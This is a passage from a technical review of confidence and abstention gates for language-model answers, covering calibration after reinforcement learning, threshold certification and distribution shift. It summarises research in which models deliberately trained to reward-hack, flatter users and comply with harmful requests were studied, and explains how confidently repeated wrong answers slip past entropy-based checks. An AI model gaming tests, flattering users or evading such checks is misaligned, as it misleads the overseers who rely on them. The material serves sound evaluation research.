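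The damage is sometimes easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that preference-trained versions of their models looked badly calibrated, but that temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Preference training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme in a fairly uniform way. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that adjusting a single temperature can't correct.

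### What correctness rewards do

That warning applies to current reasoning models, which developers train with much more reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a checkable answer, a program grades them, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The model's confidence doesn't affect the reward.

Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tested it on competition maths. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already badly overconfident, and training made this somewhat worse. Confidence also varied less between answers, which gives a gate less variation to separate them by. The paper defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but 0.88 seems far too high for a long solution, so the figure may be for a shorter stretch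 of text or may be an average.

They also argue that the reward itself forces the model to put all its probability on a single solution, but the proof doesn't establish this, because a model that splits its probability among three correct solutions also gets the full reward. Still, nothing in the reward discourages this collapse, and a model that learns to be nearly certain on training problems can stay nearly certain on new problems where its answer is wrong. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites earlier work on such an "entropy collapse", in which fast early learning makes the model overconfident and stops it from exploring other solutions.

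Training that narrows a model's output distribution can disable a gate based on resampling. If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the chance that ten samples all give it is 0.6%. If training raises that rate to 95%, the chance rises to 60%. Some variation remains in practice, as Hägele and colleagues found in the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini. But a threshold set before training narrows the distribution may be wrong afterwards.

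Nakkiran and colleagues found a separate effect from reasoning at length before answering, which made pretrained models underconfident on maths questions. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak majority. A gate that treated a 60% share as a 60% chance of being right would withhold many correct answers. Instruction-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

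These results are about agreement between samples, so they don't show whether longer reasoning makes a model's stated confidence more accurate or only higher. Both are plausible, because reasoning can expose a mistake but can also add arguments for a wrong answer. An operator who uses stated confidence with a reasoning model should therefore measure calibration separately for short and long responses, especially since a study in the comparison of output monitors found that stated confidence can even be inverted.

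### Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to how developers test models. On most benchmarks, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

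"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence level t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and declining earns 0. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper lists it as 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so declining is better. At a 75% chance, answering and declining are worth the same.

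An entropy gate can still catch a model that has learned to guess, if its guesses vary between samples. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. But accuracy-only grading also rewards making the same guess every time, which the gate can't detect. Suppose three dates have chances of 40%, 30% and 30% of being right. A model that names them in those proportions is right 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²), while one that always names the first is right 40% of the time. The second model gets the better grade, and because its entropy is zero, it passes the gate even though it is wrong in 60% of such cases.

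This argument describes incentives but doesn't measure how much they contribute. Benchmarks also aren't training rewards, though developers who compete on them have reason to train for what they measure. The arithmetic applies directly when the training reward is accuracy.

### Training for calibrated confidence

One remedy is to add calibration to the reward. RLCR does this with the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The average penalty is lowest when the model states the true probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60%, stating 60% gives an average penalty of 0.24, while stating 100% gives 0.40.

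Ma, Wen and colleagues found in tests that RLCR and a related method improved calibration but lost accuracy compared with ordinary training. They attribute this to a conflict between the goals of accuracy and calibration. In an overconfident model, changes that make right answers more probable also tend to raise confidence, while the calibration reward pushes it down.

The paper's method has the model write its solution and then its confidence, and rewards each separately. The target for the confidence combines whether that solution was right with how many of the model's solutions to the same problem were right, which is less noisy than a single result. Across five maths benchmarks, accuracy matched that of ordinary training. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original Qwen3-8B, so the confidence was still off by about 13 percentage points on average.

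*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that accuracy and calibration improved together on maths and code. Its method computes confidence directly from the model instead of having the model write it as text, which makes the confidence easier to train. Both results suggest that the loss of accuracy is avoidable and comes from how a method combines the goals.

In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent overconfidence from developing. They observed that calibration was best early in training and then got worse, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method saves a copy of the early model and penalises the final model for moving away from the copy's probabilities. If the early model gave two options 70% and 30% and the final model gives them 99% and 1%, the penalty is 0.78. If the early model had already given them 98% and 2%, the penalty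 for the same final probabilities is only 0.004. The final model can therefore stay confident where the early one was, but is penalised for becoming more confident elsewhere. They tested the method on image classification and on fine-tuning for multiple-choice questions, not on reinforcement learning.

Another approach corrects the post-trained model's confidence without changing the model itself. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does this using the pretrained model, which is better calibrated. It warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that can still be wrong.

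More accurate stated confidence helps only gates that use it. Rewarding the confidence text separately doesn't make the model's solutions more varied, so the model could still give the same wrong answer ten times and pass a semantic entropy gate.

### When agreement becomes the training target

Developers can also train directly on entropy or agreement. Tjandra and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to reply "I don't know the answer" to questions on which its semantic entropy was high, and to give its own usual answer to the rest. For long answers, this reduced hallucinations by up to 30% compared with earlier methods, and it didn't require answers marked right or wrong. But it also trained the model to repeat any wrong answer it had given with low entropy.

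Consistency training goes further and directly rewards the model for giving similar answers across samples, wordings or formats. This can leave an entropy gate unable to detect errors, even when accuracy doesn't change. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time on 80 questions, and on another 20 questions gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time. Its accuracy is 80%. The entropy is 0.33 nats on the easier questions and 0.67 on the harder ones, so a gate can separate them. If training then makes the model always give its most common answer, it gets all 80 easier questions right and all 20 harder ones wrong. Accuracy is still 80%, but entropy is now zero on every question, so the gate can't detect any of the errors.

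*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, examines whether training for agreement also entrenches bad behaviour. Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. One method selects the completion in which the model is most confident. Another keeps an answer only if the model gives the same one in a different format. A third trains the model to respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would without the cue. The table shows how often the 602 training runs made bad behaviour less frequent.

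| Behaviour | Example | Runs in which it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Broadly harmful answers after training on risky financial advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking | Writing code that only passes the known tests | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | Rating a review by an irrelevant word | 50% |
| Sycophancy | Confirming a user's wrong answer | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that training for agreement removes behaviours that vary and strengthens stable ones. The reward-hacking models used many different tricks, while the sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. A sycophantic model asked to confirm that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6) can answer yes every time.

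Agreement may not be the whole cause. In a control experiment, the models trained on single answers they had generated, with no selection. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell about as often as with the consistency methods, so much of that benefit seems to come from training on self-generated text. Sycophancy did not rise in the control, which suggests that selection caused the increase. But selecting answers with an outside reward model also raised sycophancy, so selection can have this effect even when it isn't based on agreement.

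Sycophancy increased by an average of about 20 percentage points in Llama models without instruction training, but barely changed in the instruction-trained versions. The study used artificial misbehaviour, used language models to judge much of it, and didn't test models that deceive strategically. It is good evidence that training for agreement can make behaviour worse, but not that it usually will in commercial models.

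Compliance with harmful requests also rose, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on the StrongREJECT benchmark, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals too, so this effect may not be specific to consistency training. Still, a model could score better on an agreement gate after training and also be more likely to help with something dangerous.

Africa and Mani did not test gates, but their results bear on any gate that treats agreement as a good sign. After developers train a model to agree with itself, high agreement partly reflects that training, so it isn't independent evidence that the answers are right or the behaviour is good. An operator would need a new set of graded answers from the trained model, including cases where the user is confidently wrong, to find out what agreement still predicts.

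## How is the threshold chosen, and what does a guarantee cover?

An operator normally sets the threshold on held-out data, meaning questions with graded answers that were not used to build the score. The gate releases an answer if its score is at or below the threshold. The operator usually picks the highest threshold at which the accepted-error rate on the held-out questions meets a target.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 held-out questions, gets 250 of them wrong, and the score is semantic entropy from ten samples.

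| Threshold (nats) | Released | Wrong among released | Coverage | Accepted-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2.0% |
| 0.33 | 600 | 18 | 60% | 3.0% |
| 0.67 | 720 | 43 | 72% | 6.0% |
| 1.03 | 850 | 119 | 85% | 14.0% |
| No gate | 1,000 | 250 | 100% | 25.0% |

The rule picks a threshold of 0.33 for a 5% target and 1.03 for a 15% target. At the higher threshold, the user gets 250 more answers, 101 of them wrong.

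The operator can change the threshold at any time because it sits outside the model, whereas a model trained to say "I don't know" has whatever coverage its training produced. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the two approaches at equal coverage on three models and three sets of factual questions. Its method, which puts a threshold on a probe's confidence, had an average error rate 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points lower than three methods of abstention training. With good confidence scores, both approaches were about equally good at choosing which questions to decline, and abstention training helped mainly by improving the answers. The result supports external thresholds in general, but the method used a probe rather than entropy.

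### The risk–coverage curve

The risk–coverage curve plots the accepted-error rate against coverage for every threshold. For a model that is wrong 25% of the time, a perfect score would keep the curve at zero up to 75% coverage, after which only wrong answers are left to release. A useless score would give a flat line at 25%. The area under the curve (AURC) summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. Subtracting the area for a perfect score gives the excess area (E-AURC).

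An area metric averages over all levels of coverage, including many the operator would never use. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, therefore also measure how closely a gate's error rate matches its target. They set the threshold on held-out data for targets from 5% to 30%, then average the absolute difference between each target and the error rate on new test questions, which they call the target calibration error. If a gate is tuned to a 10% error rate, it is off by 4 points whether 14% or 6% of the answers it releases are wrong, although only the 14% rate exceeds the target.

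The study tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, biomedical and medical exam questions. On trivia, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.88, which looks good enough for a gate. But with the 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on the biomedical questions, none of the entropy-based scores could bring the error rate among accepted answers to 15% or lower without withholding nearly every answer. Phillips and colleagues call this limit a risk floor.

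The floor comes from confident errors, which pass even the strictest threshold. AUROC can still be high, because the score separates the remaining answers well.

Phillips and colleagues then combined each entropy score with a probe trained on marked answers to predict whether the model would be right. The combination lowered the floor and generally improved both the excess area and the target calibration error. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on the medical exam questions, where the models were least accurate. The entropy-based gates missed strict targets by a wide margin, but part of that gap may come from the scoring, which used the model's ungated error rate whenever a gate released no answers. The study covers only short answers from small models, so the floor for a leading commercial model is unknown.

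### Setting the threshold by cost

An operator who can assign values to right and wrong answers can set the threshold without a target error rate. The gate releases an answer when the expected value of releasing it is positive, the same calculation that underlies the benchmark penalty Kalai and colleagues propose. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −9 and a withheld one 0, the answer's probability of being right has to be above 0.9.

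This rule applies to each answer separately, whereas a target error rate is an average over all released answers. In the table above, loosening the threshold from 0.33 to 0.67 adds 120 answers, of which 25 (21%) are wrong. A target of 10% permits this because the other released answers are more reliable and keep the error rate across all 720 at 6%. Under the cost rule, the gate would withhold those 120 answers, since as a group they are right only 79% of the time.

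Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, trace the cost-based approach to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. They set the cost of a wrong answer at 1 and the cost of withholding at γ, so a gate's average cost per question is

(accepted-error rate × coverage) + γ × (1 − coverage)

At the threshold of 0.33, the expected loss is 0.018 + 0.4γ, compared with 0.25 for releasing every answer and γ for withholding every answer. The gate therefore beats both alternatives only if withholding an answer is between 3% and 58% as bad as giving a wrong one. If a wrong answer is 100 times as bad as no answer, the operator would do better to switch this model off than to use this gate.

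Different users have different values of γ, so Estienne and colleagues average the cost over all of them. A setting called n determines the weights, and the result is the family of metrics called ECUASₙ. For n = 0, which they recommend when confident errors have severe consequences, low withholding costs count most. For open-ended questions, an answer with stated or computed uncertainty u (1 minus the confidence) then costs

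u if it is right, and u − ln u if it is wrong

The penalty for a right answer given with 99% confidence is 0.01. For a wrong answer, it is 4.62 at 99% confidence and 1.32 at 60%. When n is very large, the metric approaches the plain error rate, and confidence hardly affects it.

AURC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not detect confidence that is uniformly too high. Estienne and colleagues show this on 455 trivia questions whose answers they marked by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, AURC was about the same for stated confidence (0.024) and for the probability of the answer's tokens (0.025). Token probability was clearly better on ECUAS₀, scoring 0.27 against 0.46 for stated confidence. That difference matters if the threshold is set directly from costs. Estienne and colleagues say their metrics may not suit an operator who instead tunes the threshold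 on marked answers.

### From a sample to a guarantee

The 3.0% in the table comes from one sample of questions, and the true rate could be higher. A guarantee replaces the observed rate with an upper confidence bound, which the true rate exceeds only with a small probability δ. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) introduces CIC, a method that computes this bound for each candidate threshold and picks the loosest threshold whose bound is at or below the target.

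They use two bounds. Hoeffding's bound, for n released answers, is

observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The Clopper–Pearson bound is the true error rate at which a sample would contain the observed number of errors or fewer with probability δ. Suppose the operator had fixed the threshold of 0.33 before looking at the data, and δ is 5%. The 600 released answers contain 18 errors, a rate of 3.0%. If the true rate were about 4.4%, a sample of 600 would contain 18 or fewer errors only 5% of the time, so the bound is about 4.4%. Hoeffding's formula adds √(2.996 / 1,200), or 5.0 percentage points, to the observed rate, which gives a bound of about 8.0%.

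The same data therefore meet a 5% target under the Clopper–Pearson bound but not under Hoeffding's. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it doesn't use the fact that errors are rare. At the same observed error rate, certifying 5% with it would take about 3,750 released answers. Even with no errors, certifying 5% with Clopper–Pearson takes 59 released answers, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

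Dong and Shinnou tested CIC with semantic entropy on seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, splitting the data 100 times into a tuning half and a test half. On TriviaQA with a target error rate of 5%, Hoeffding's bound yielded no certified threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The Clopper–Pearson bound yielded one in every split for four models, which answered 57% to 72% of the questions with average error rates of about 4%. With a target of 20% or more, the gates released every answer, because no model was wrong more than 17% of the time even without a gate.

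### Why searching needs a correction

The 4.4% bound holds for a threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes is more likely to pick one that happened to have few errors in this sample. Suppose 20 thresholds all have true error rates just above the target. If each were tested on separate data and had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Thresholds tested on the same data accept many of the same outputs, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

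The simplest correction requires the operator to list all K thresholds beforehand and divides δ by K. With 100 thresholds, each gets a δ of 0.05%, and the Clopper–Pearson bound for the 18 errors in 600 rises from about 4.4% to about 6.0%, so the gate no longer meets the 5% target.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this loss. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, moves to looser ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first failure. In the table, the threshold of 0 passes with a bound of about 3.6%, 0.33 passes with 4.4%, and 0.67 fails, so the operator uses 0.33. The operator doesn't have to divide δ among the thresholds, because the procedure can go wrong only if it passes the first threshold whose true rate is above the target, which has a probability of at most δ. But the strictest threshold must release enough answers. With a 5% target, a threshold that releases 58 answers fails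 even if all of them are right.

Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee with δ/K, but they use the uncorrected δ in their experiments, citing fixed-sequence testing as the reason. That procedure stops at the first failure, whereas their printed algorithm tries every observed score as a threshold and keeps the loosest that passes, even if stricter ones failed. The algorithm couldn't stop at the first failure, because the first threshold it tries releases only one answer, too few to meet any reasonable target. The proof therefore doesn't cover the experiments, although the measured error rates stayed below the target in nearly all cases.

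One exception was a Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Clopper–Pearson certified a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error in those 14 was 5.5%. Even a correct procedure guarantees only that it will rarely certify a threshold whose error exceeds the target, and finding no threshold counts as a success. When a target is barely achievable, the few thresholds that pass are likely to have passed by chance.

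### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, control a different quantity. Their score counts how many of ten further samples agree with the model's answer, and the gate withholds the answer if the count is too low. Their rule picks the loosest threshold for which

(wrong answers released + 1) / (held-out questions + 1) ≤ target

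The extra 1 allows for a wrong answer to the next question. If the held-out questions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability, the chance that the gate releases a wrong answer to the next question is at most the target. The rule needs no correction for trying many thresholds, because tightening the threshold never increases the number of wrong answers released. The accepted-error rate can rise as the threshold tightens, because a stricter threshold can remove a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

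The denominator includes every question, even those whose answers the gate withholds. In the table, a threshold of 0.67 gives 44/1,001, or 4.4%, so it meets a 5% target under this rule, even though 6.0% of the answers users see are wrong. The gap can be much larger when the gate releases few answers. A gate that releases only 100 of 1,000 answers, 43 of them wrong, also gets 4.4%.

The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues offer stricter versions that hold with high probability for the sample at hand. They report that the method kept its error rate within the target on two question sets when tested with Google's now outdated Gemini Pro.

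Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that users care about how likely an answer is to be correct when they receive one. Their method first fixes the share of questions to answer. With 999 held-out questions and a target coverage of 60%, the threshold is the 600th-lowest uncertainty score. The method then uses the share of correct answers that pass the threshold to derive a lower bound on the accuracy of the released answers.

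That second step seems too optimistic because the proof treats the model's accuracy on the held-out questions as its true accuracy. If 750 of the 999 answers are right and 582 of those are among the 600 released, the bound is 96.8%, only 0.2 points below the observed 97%. The Clopper–Pearson bound for the same 600 answers is 95.6%. The method's best average accuracy over six question sets was 75%, so on average a quarter of the released answers were wrong.

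### When the target is out of reach

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a check that an operator can run before any tuning. If a model is wrong at a rate μ and the target is α, any gate must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the answers. For μ = 25% and α = 5%, this is 21%. Only a perfect score reaches that minimum, since it would withhold nothing but wrong answers. With a score whose AUROC is 0.79, and with bell-shaped scores as assumed earlier, the gate would have to withhold about 77%. The target is the same in both cases, but the user gets 79 answers per 100 questions from one gate and 23 from the other.

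Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, score and target error rate, with targets of 20% or less. The tasks included extracting names from text, filling in data fields, and answering questions. Depending on the bound, 51, 72 or 80 combinations (7% to 11%) received a certificate. None of these exceeded its target on the test data, but about one certificate in 300 did across five random splits. Most of the other combinations failed because the models were wrong far more often than the target allowed. On real Google queries, for instance, the models were wrong 80% of the time on average, and no threshold passed even with a 20% target.

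A guarantee on accepted errors does not ensure that a gate is useful. A gate that releases 1% of answers can satisfy it, and a gate that releases none satisfies it automatically. An operator should therefore also ask what share of answers the gate releases at the certified threshold.

### What else the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average over all released answers. Suppose 60 of the 600 released answers are about drug doses, and 12 of the 18 errors are among them. The error rate is then 20% for doses and 1.1% for everything else, but the 4.4% certificate is still valid. An operator who needs a limit on dose errors has to test those answers separately, and 60 answers are too few to certify a low rate. The average also counts every error equally, whether it is a wrong dose or a misspelt name.

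The guarantee also assumes that later questions are like the held-out ones, and it no longer holds if the questions or the model change. The Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds also require the cases to be independent, a stronger condition than exchangeability. If 600 questions come from 30 documents, misreading one document can cause 20 errors at once, and the bounds understate the true uncertainty.

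Finally, a certificate depends on how answers are marked, just as an AUROC does, so a certificate of 5% errors means something very different under a lenient marking rule than under a strict one. Dong and Shinnou accepted a TriviaQA answer if its sentence similarity to the reference was high enough, and measured error rates of 9% to 16% for three Qwen2.5 models. Kotte required an exact match and measured an average error rate of 44% for five models, including the same three. Different prompts and question samples may explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the marking.

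Errors missed in marking make the bound too low. If the marking overlooks 12 more errors among the 600 released answers, the true count is 30, so the observed rate should be 5.0% instead of 3.0%, and the bound about 6.7% instead of 4.4%. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues account for this by checking 100 automatic marks by hand. On a set with many long answers, a word-overlap score made 45 mistakes, while a language model used as a judge made 4. From those 4 mistakes, they calculate that the true error rate is, on average, at most 5 points above the measured one. This precaution is sensible, but a 5-point allowance uses up a 5% target.

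### Limiting false alarms, and the problem of rare harms

An operator can also set the threshold to limit false alarms. Li and colleagues, in their work on multiple testing, compare a new score with those of held-out questions that the model answers correctly. The gate stops an answer if

(1 + number of those scores that are at least as high) / (1 + number of questions)

is at or below a chosen level, such as 10%. It then stops only about 10% of good answers, whatever the share of bad ones. There is no matching guarantee for the share of bad answers it catches. At 10% false alarms, semantic entropy caught 76% to 87% of the bad cases on TriviaQA, and 51% to 57% on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation. These figures are probably too high for ordinary use. A question counted as good only if at least 18 of 20 samples matched the reference, which guarantees that the good cases have consistent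 answers.

A false-alarm rate of 5% or 10% may be tolerable when a quarter of the answers are wrong. It is a serious problem when the gate looks for something rare. Suppose one output in 10,000 is harmful, and a gate catches 90% of harmful outputs and falsely stops 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million outputs:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 49,995 | 50,085 |
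| Released | 10 | 949,905 | 949,915 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The gate raises about 556 false alarms for each harmful output it catches, so its precision, the share of stopped outputs that are harmful, is about 0.2%. If a reviewer spends one minute on each stopped output, checking those from the million outputs takes about 835 hours, almost all of it spent on harmless text. For half of the stopped outputs to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%.

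The guarantees described above don't help much here. A promise that at most 1% of released outputs are harmful holds even without a gate, because the rate is already 0.01%. The gate in the table lowers it to about 0.001%. To certify that figure with 95% confidence, someone would have to check about 300,000 released outputs and find no harmful ones, but a gate with exactly this rate would probably let through about three among that many. Measuring the catch rate on a collection of known harmful outputs takes much less work, but the result depends on how well the collection represents the harmful outputs the gate will receive in use.

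## What happens when the inputs or the model change?

A certificate for a gate holds only while later questions are exchangeable with the held-out ones. In use, both the questions and the model change, and the resulting failure is easy to miss. Here is how a gate with a fixed threshold might perform on 1,000 questions before and after such a change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 600 |
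| Wrong among released | 21 | 90 |
| Coverage | 70% | 60% |
| Accepted-error rate | 3% | 15% |

The system's logs show the operator that coverage has dropped by 10 percentage points, but this could just mean that the questions got harder and the gate is correctly withholding more answers. The accepted-error rate has risen fivefold, which the operator can discover only by having released answers marked. A small sample is enough to detect a change this large. If someone marks 50 randomly chosen released answers and raises an alarm at five or more errors, the chance of an alarm is 89% after the change and 2% before it.

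### How each change moves the score

New subject matter can raise or lower entropy. If the model has learned little about the subject and its guesses vary, entropy rises and the gate withholds more. But the model may repeat an answer that used to be right. Asked for a tax rate that changed last month, it can give the old rate in all ten samples, so the entropy is zero and the gate lets the wrong answer through.

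Changing the language affects both the model that answers and the entailment model that compares the answers. If the entailment model fails to match sentences with the same meaning in the new language, ten equivalent answers can end up in ten clusters and score 2.30 nats instead of zero. If it matches sentences too readily, contradictory answers share a cluster and pass the gate. Token-based scores can also change, because a model may split the same word into more tokens in one language than in another.

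Changing the mix of easy and hard questions does not affect each question's score, but it changes how many wrong answers reach the gate. This is why the accepted-error rate in the earlier example rose from 10% to 25% on harder questions.

Kossen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on trivia questions with and without a passage that made the answer easy to find. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. But if a passage is out of date, all the samples may copy its error, and the entropy could fall just as far.

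Semantic entropy also depends on the form of the question. Kossen and colleagues point out that it is generally lower for yes-or-no questions, because few meanings are possible. With two possible answers, the maximum is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A threshold of 1.03 nats, tuned on open questions, would release every answer to a yes-or-no question, even if the samples split evenly.

A new model version can lower the entropy of both right and wrong answers if its training narrowed the output distribution. A lower sampling temperature does the same. For example, if a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the entropy is 0.50 nats. It falls to 0.22 at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 0.60 at 1.5. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method wasn't particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. This doesn't show that a fixed threshold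 will still work when those details change, because all the scores can rise or fall without changing order.

### Lost rankings and lost thresholds

A change can make the threshold wrong, or it can make the score worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If the score still separates them as well as before, the operator can label some new answers as right or wrong and use them to choose a new threshold. If the AUROC has fallen to about 0.5, no threshold will help, and the operator needs a different score.

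Marked answers help to tell the two apart. Suppose that, before the change in the opening example, the model got 250 of the 1,000 questions wrong. The gate released 21 of those wrong answers, or 8.4%. At that rate, at most 84 wrong answers could pass, even if the model got every question wrong, but 90 passed after the change. So harder questions can't be the whole explanation, and wrong answers must now be getting lower scores. If the scores of right answers have fallen too, a stricter threshold may restore the old error rate, but if they haven't, the ranking has got worse. To find out, someone has to mark withheld answers as well as released ones.

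Thresholds can fail at very different rates even when the rankings are almost equally good. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, for example to route a customer's message. They tuned gates to an accepted-error rate of 10%, using familiar tasks and two extra tasks that stood in for future changes. They then applied the gates to nine changed test sets, with three training runs per model, giving 27 tests.

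Saeed and colleagues compared two gates on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, one based on the probability of the top option and the other on a score learned from several signs of uncertainty. Both measures ranked errors about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.75. The top-probability gate exceeded the 10% error target in 15 of the 27 tests, and its error rate averaged 16.0%. The learned-score gate exceeded the target in 5 tests and averaged 6.4%, but released slightly fewer answers (38% against 43%). Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the top probability doesn't transfer between tasks with very different numbers of options, whereas the learned score takes that number into account. With a 4-billion-parameter model the gap was much smaller, with the top-probability gate exceeding the target in 5 tests and the learned-score gate in 3.

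### Which scores carry over to new questions?

A detector trained on answers marked right or wrong can pick up patterns that hold only for its training questions. That is probably why the logistic regression tested by Farquhar and colleagues did worse when they trained it on a different question set from the one they tested it on. Semantic entropy did better than the regression in both cases.

Semantic entropy needs no training, so there is no mismatch between training and test questions. This gives it an advantage in this test and when the subject changes. But a gate also needs a threshold, which an operator normally chooses using marked answers. The test compared only how well the scores ranked answers across many thresholds, so it doesn't show that a threshold tuned on trivia would work for biomedical questions.

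Semantic entropy probes do involve training, but on the model's own variation instead of on correctness. Kossen and colleagues compared them with probes trained on correctness, using models with up to 70 billion parameters. On questions like those in training, the two were about level, with average differences in AUROC between −0.02 and +0.03. On unseen tasks, the semantic entropy probes were ahead for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11. (The paper describes the training data both as one task and as all tasks but one, so it is unclear how varied the training was.)

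Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, described earlier, is that variation is easier to predict from activations than truth is. The second is that a probe trained on correctness may learn to recognise subjects the model does well on, which doesn't help when the subjects change. The probes still did worse on new tasks than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. P(True) usually did about as well when the worked examples in its prompt came from another task.

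All of these comparisons use question sets with short factual answers. They are good evidence for preferring scores that don't depend on correctness labels when the subject is likely to change, but they provide little evidence about summaries or code.

### When the most confident answers are wrong

Larger changes can make even the most confident answers unreliable. Before any fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in the tests by Saeed and colleagues was right on 91% of familiar tasks but only 55% of messages from bank customers, which it had to sort into 77 possible purposes. On those messages, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 40 percentage points on average. The smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions on the bank messages and on a set of financial news topics were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. No threshold can bring the error rate on such questions down to 10%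 and still release many answers.

Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some lists, so every choice was wrong. Their full system withheld only about 40% of the answers. For the larger model, the share withheld varied from 14% to 72% between training runs.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested the effect of gradually worsening inputs on 16 image models, not language models. The models, many of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures, classified scenes such as types of land use. The researchers added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity, and measured how much accuracy improved when a gate withheld the least confident 10% of predictions. As the damage got worse, the average gain fell to about zero. For a few models it became slightly negative, so withholding predictions at random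 would have worked slightly better.

Part of that decline follows from the drop in average accuracy, from 84% on clean images to 15% under the heaviest cloud. A perfect gate that withholds 10% of predictions, all of them wrong, would raise accuracy from 84% to 93.3% on clean images but only from 15% to 16.7% under the heaviest cloud. The excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which takes the model's overall accuracy into account, is stronger evidence that the ranking got worse. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under medium cloud, where 34% of predictions were right.

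In the same study, the image models' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking under medium cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. If language models behave similarly, an operator who picks the best-calibrated model on a standard benchmark may not get the best-calibrated one in use.

### Recalibration

Ovadia and colleagues studied this problem in 2019, before today's language models, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. Lehmann and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that temperature scaling often fails under even moderate shift. Temperature scaling fitted on the old data relies on the model being equally overconfident on the new data. In the image tests, overconfidence grew as the images were more heavily damaged. For models trained on satellite and aerial pictures, the expected calibration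 error under medium cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

Saeed and colleagues report more encouraging results. After fine-tuning on familiar tasks, both Qwen3 models had an average calibration error of 0.126 on the changed test sets. Temperature scaling, also fitted on familiar data, reduced it to 0.087 for the smaller model and 0.078 for the larger. The changes, which included reordered options and a different mix of categories, were much milder than heavy cloud. Even so, the error stayed between 0.08 and 0.17 on new subjects, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on familiar tasks.

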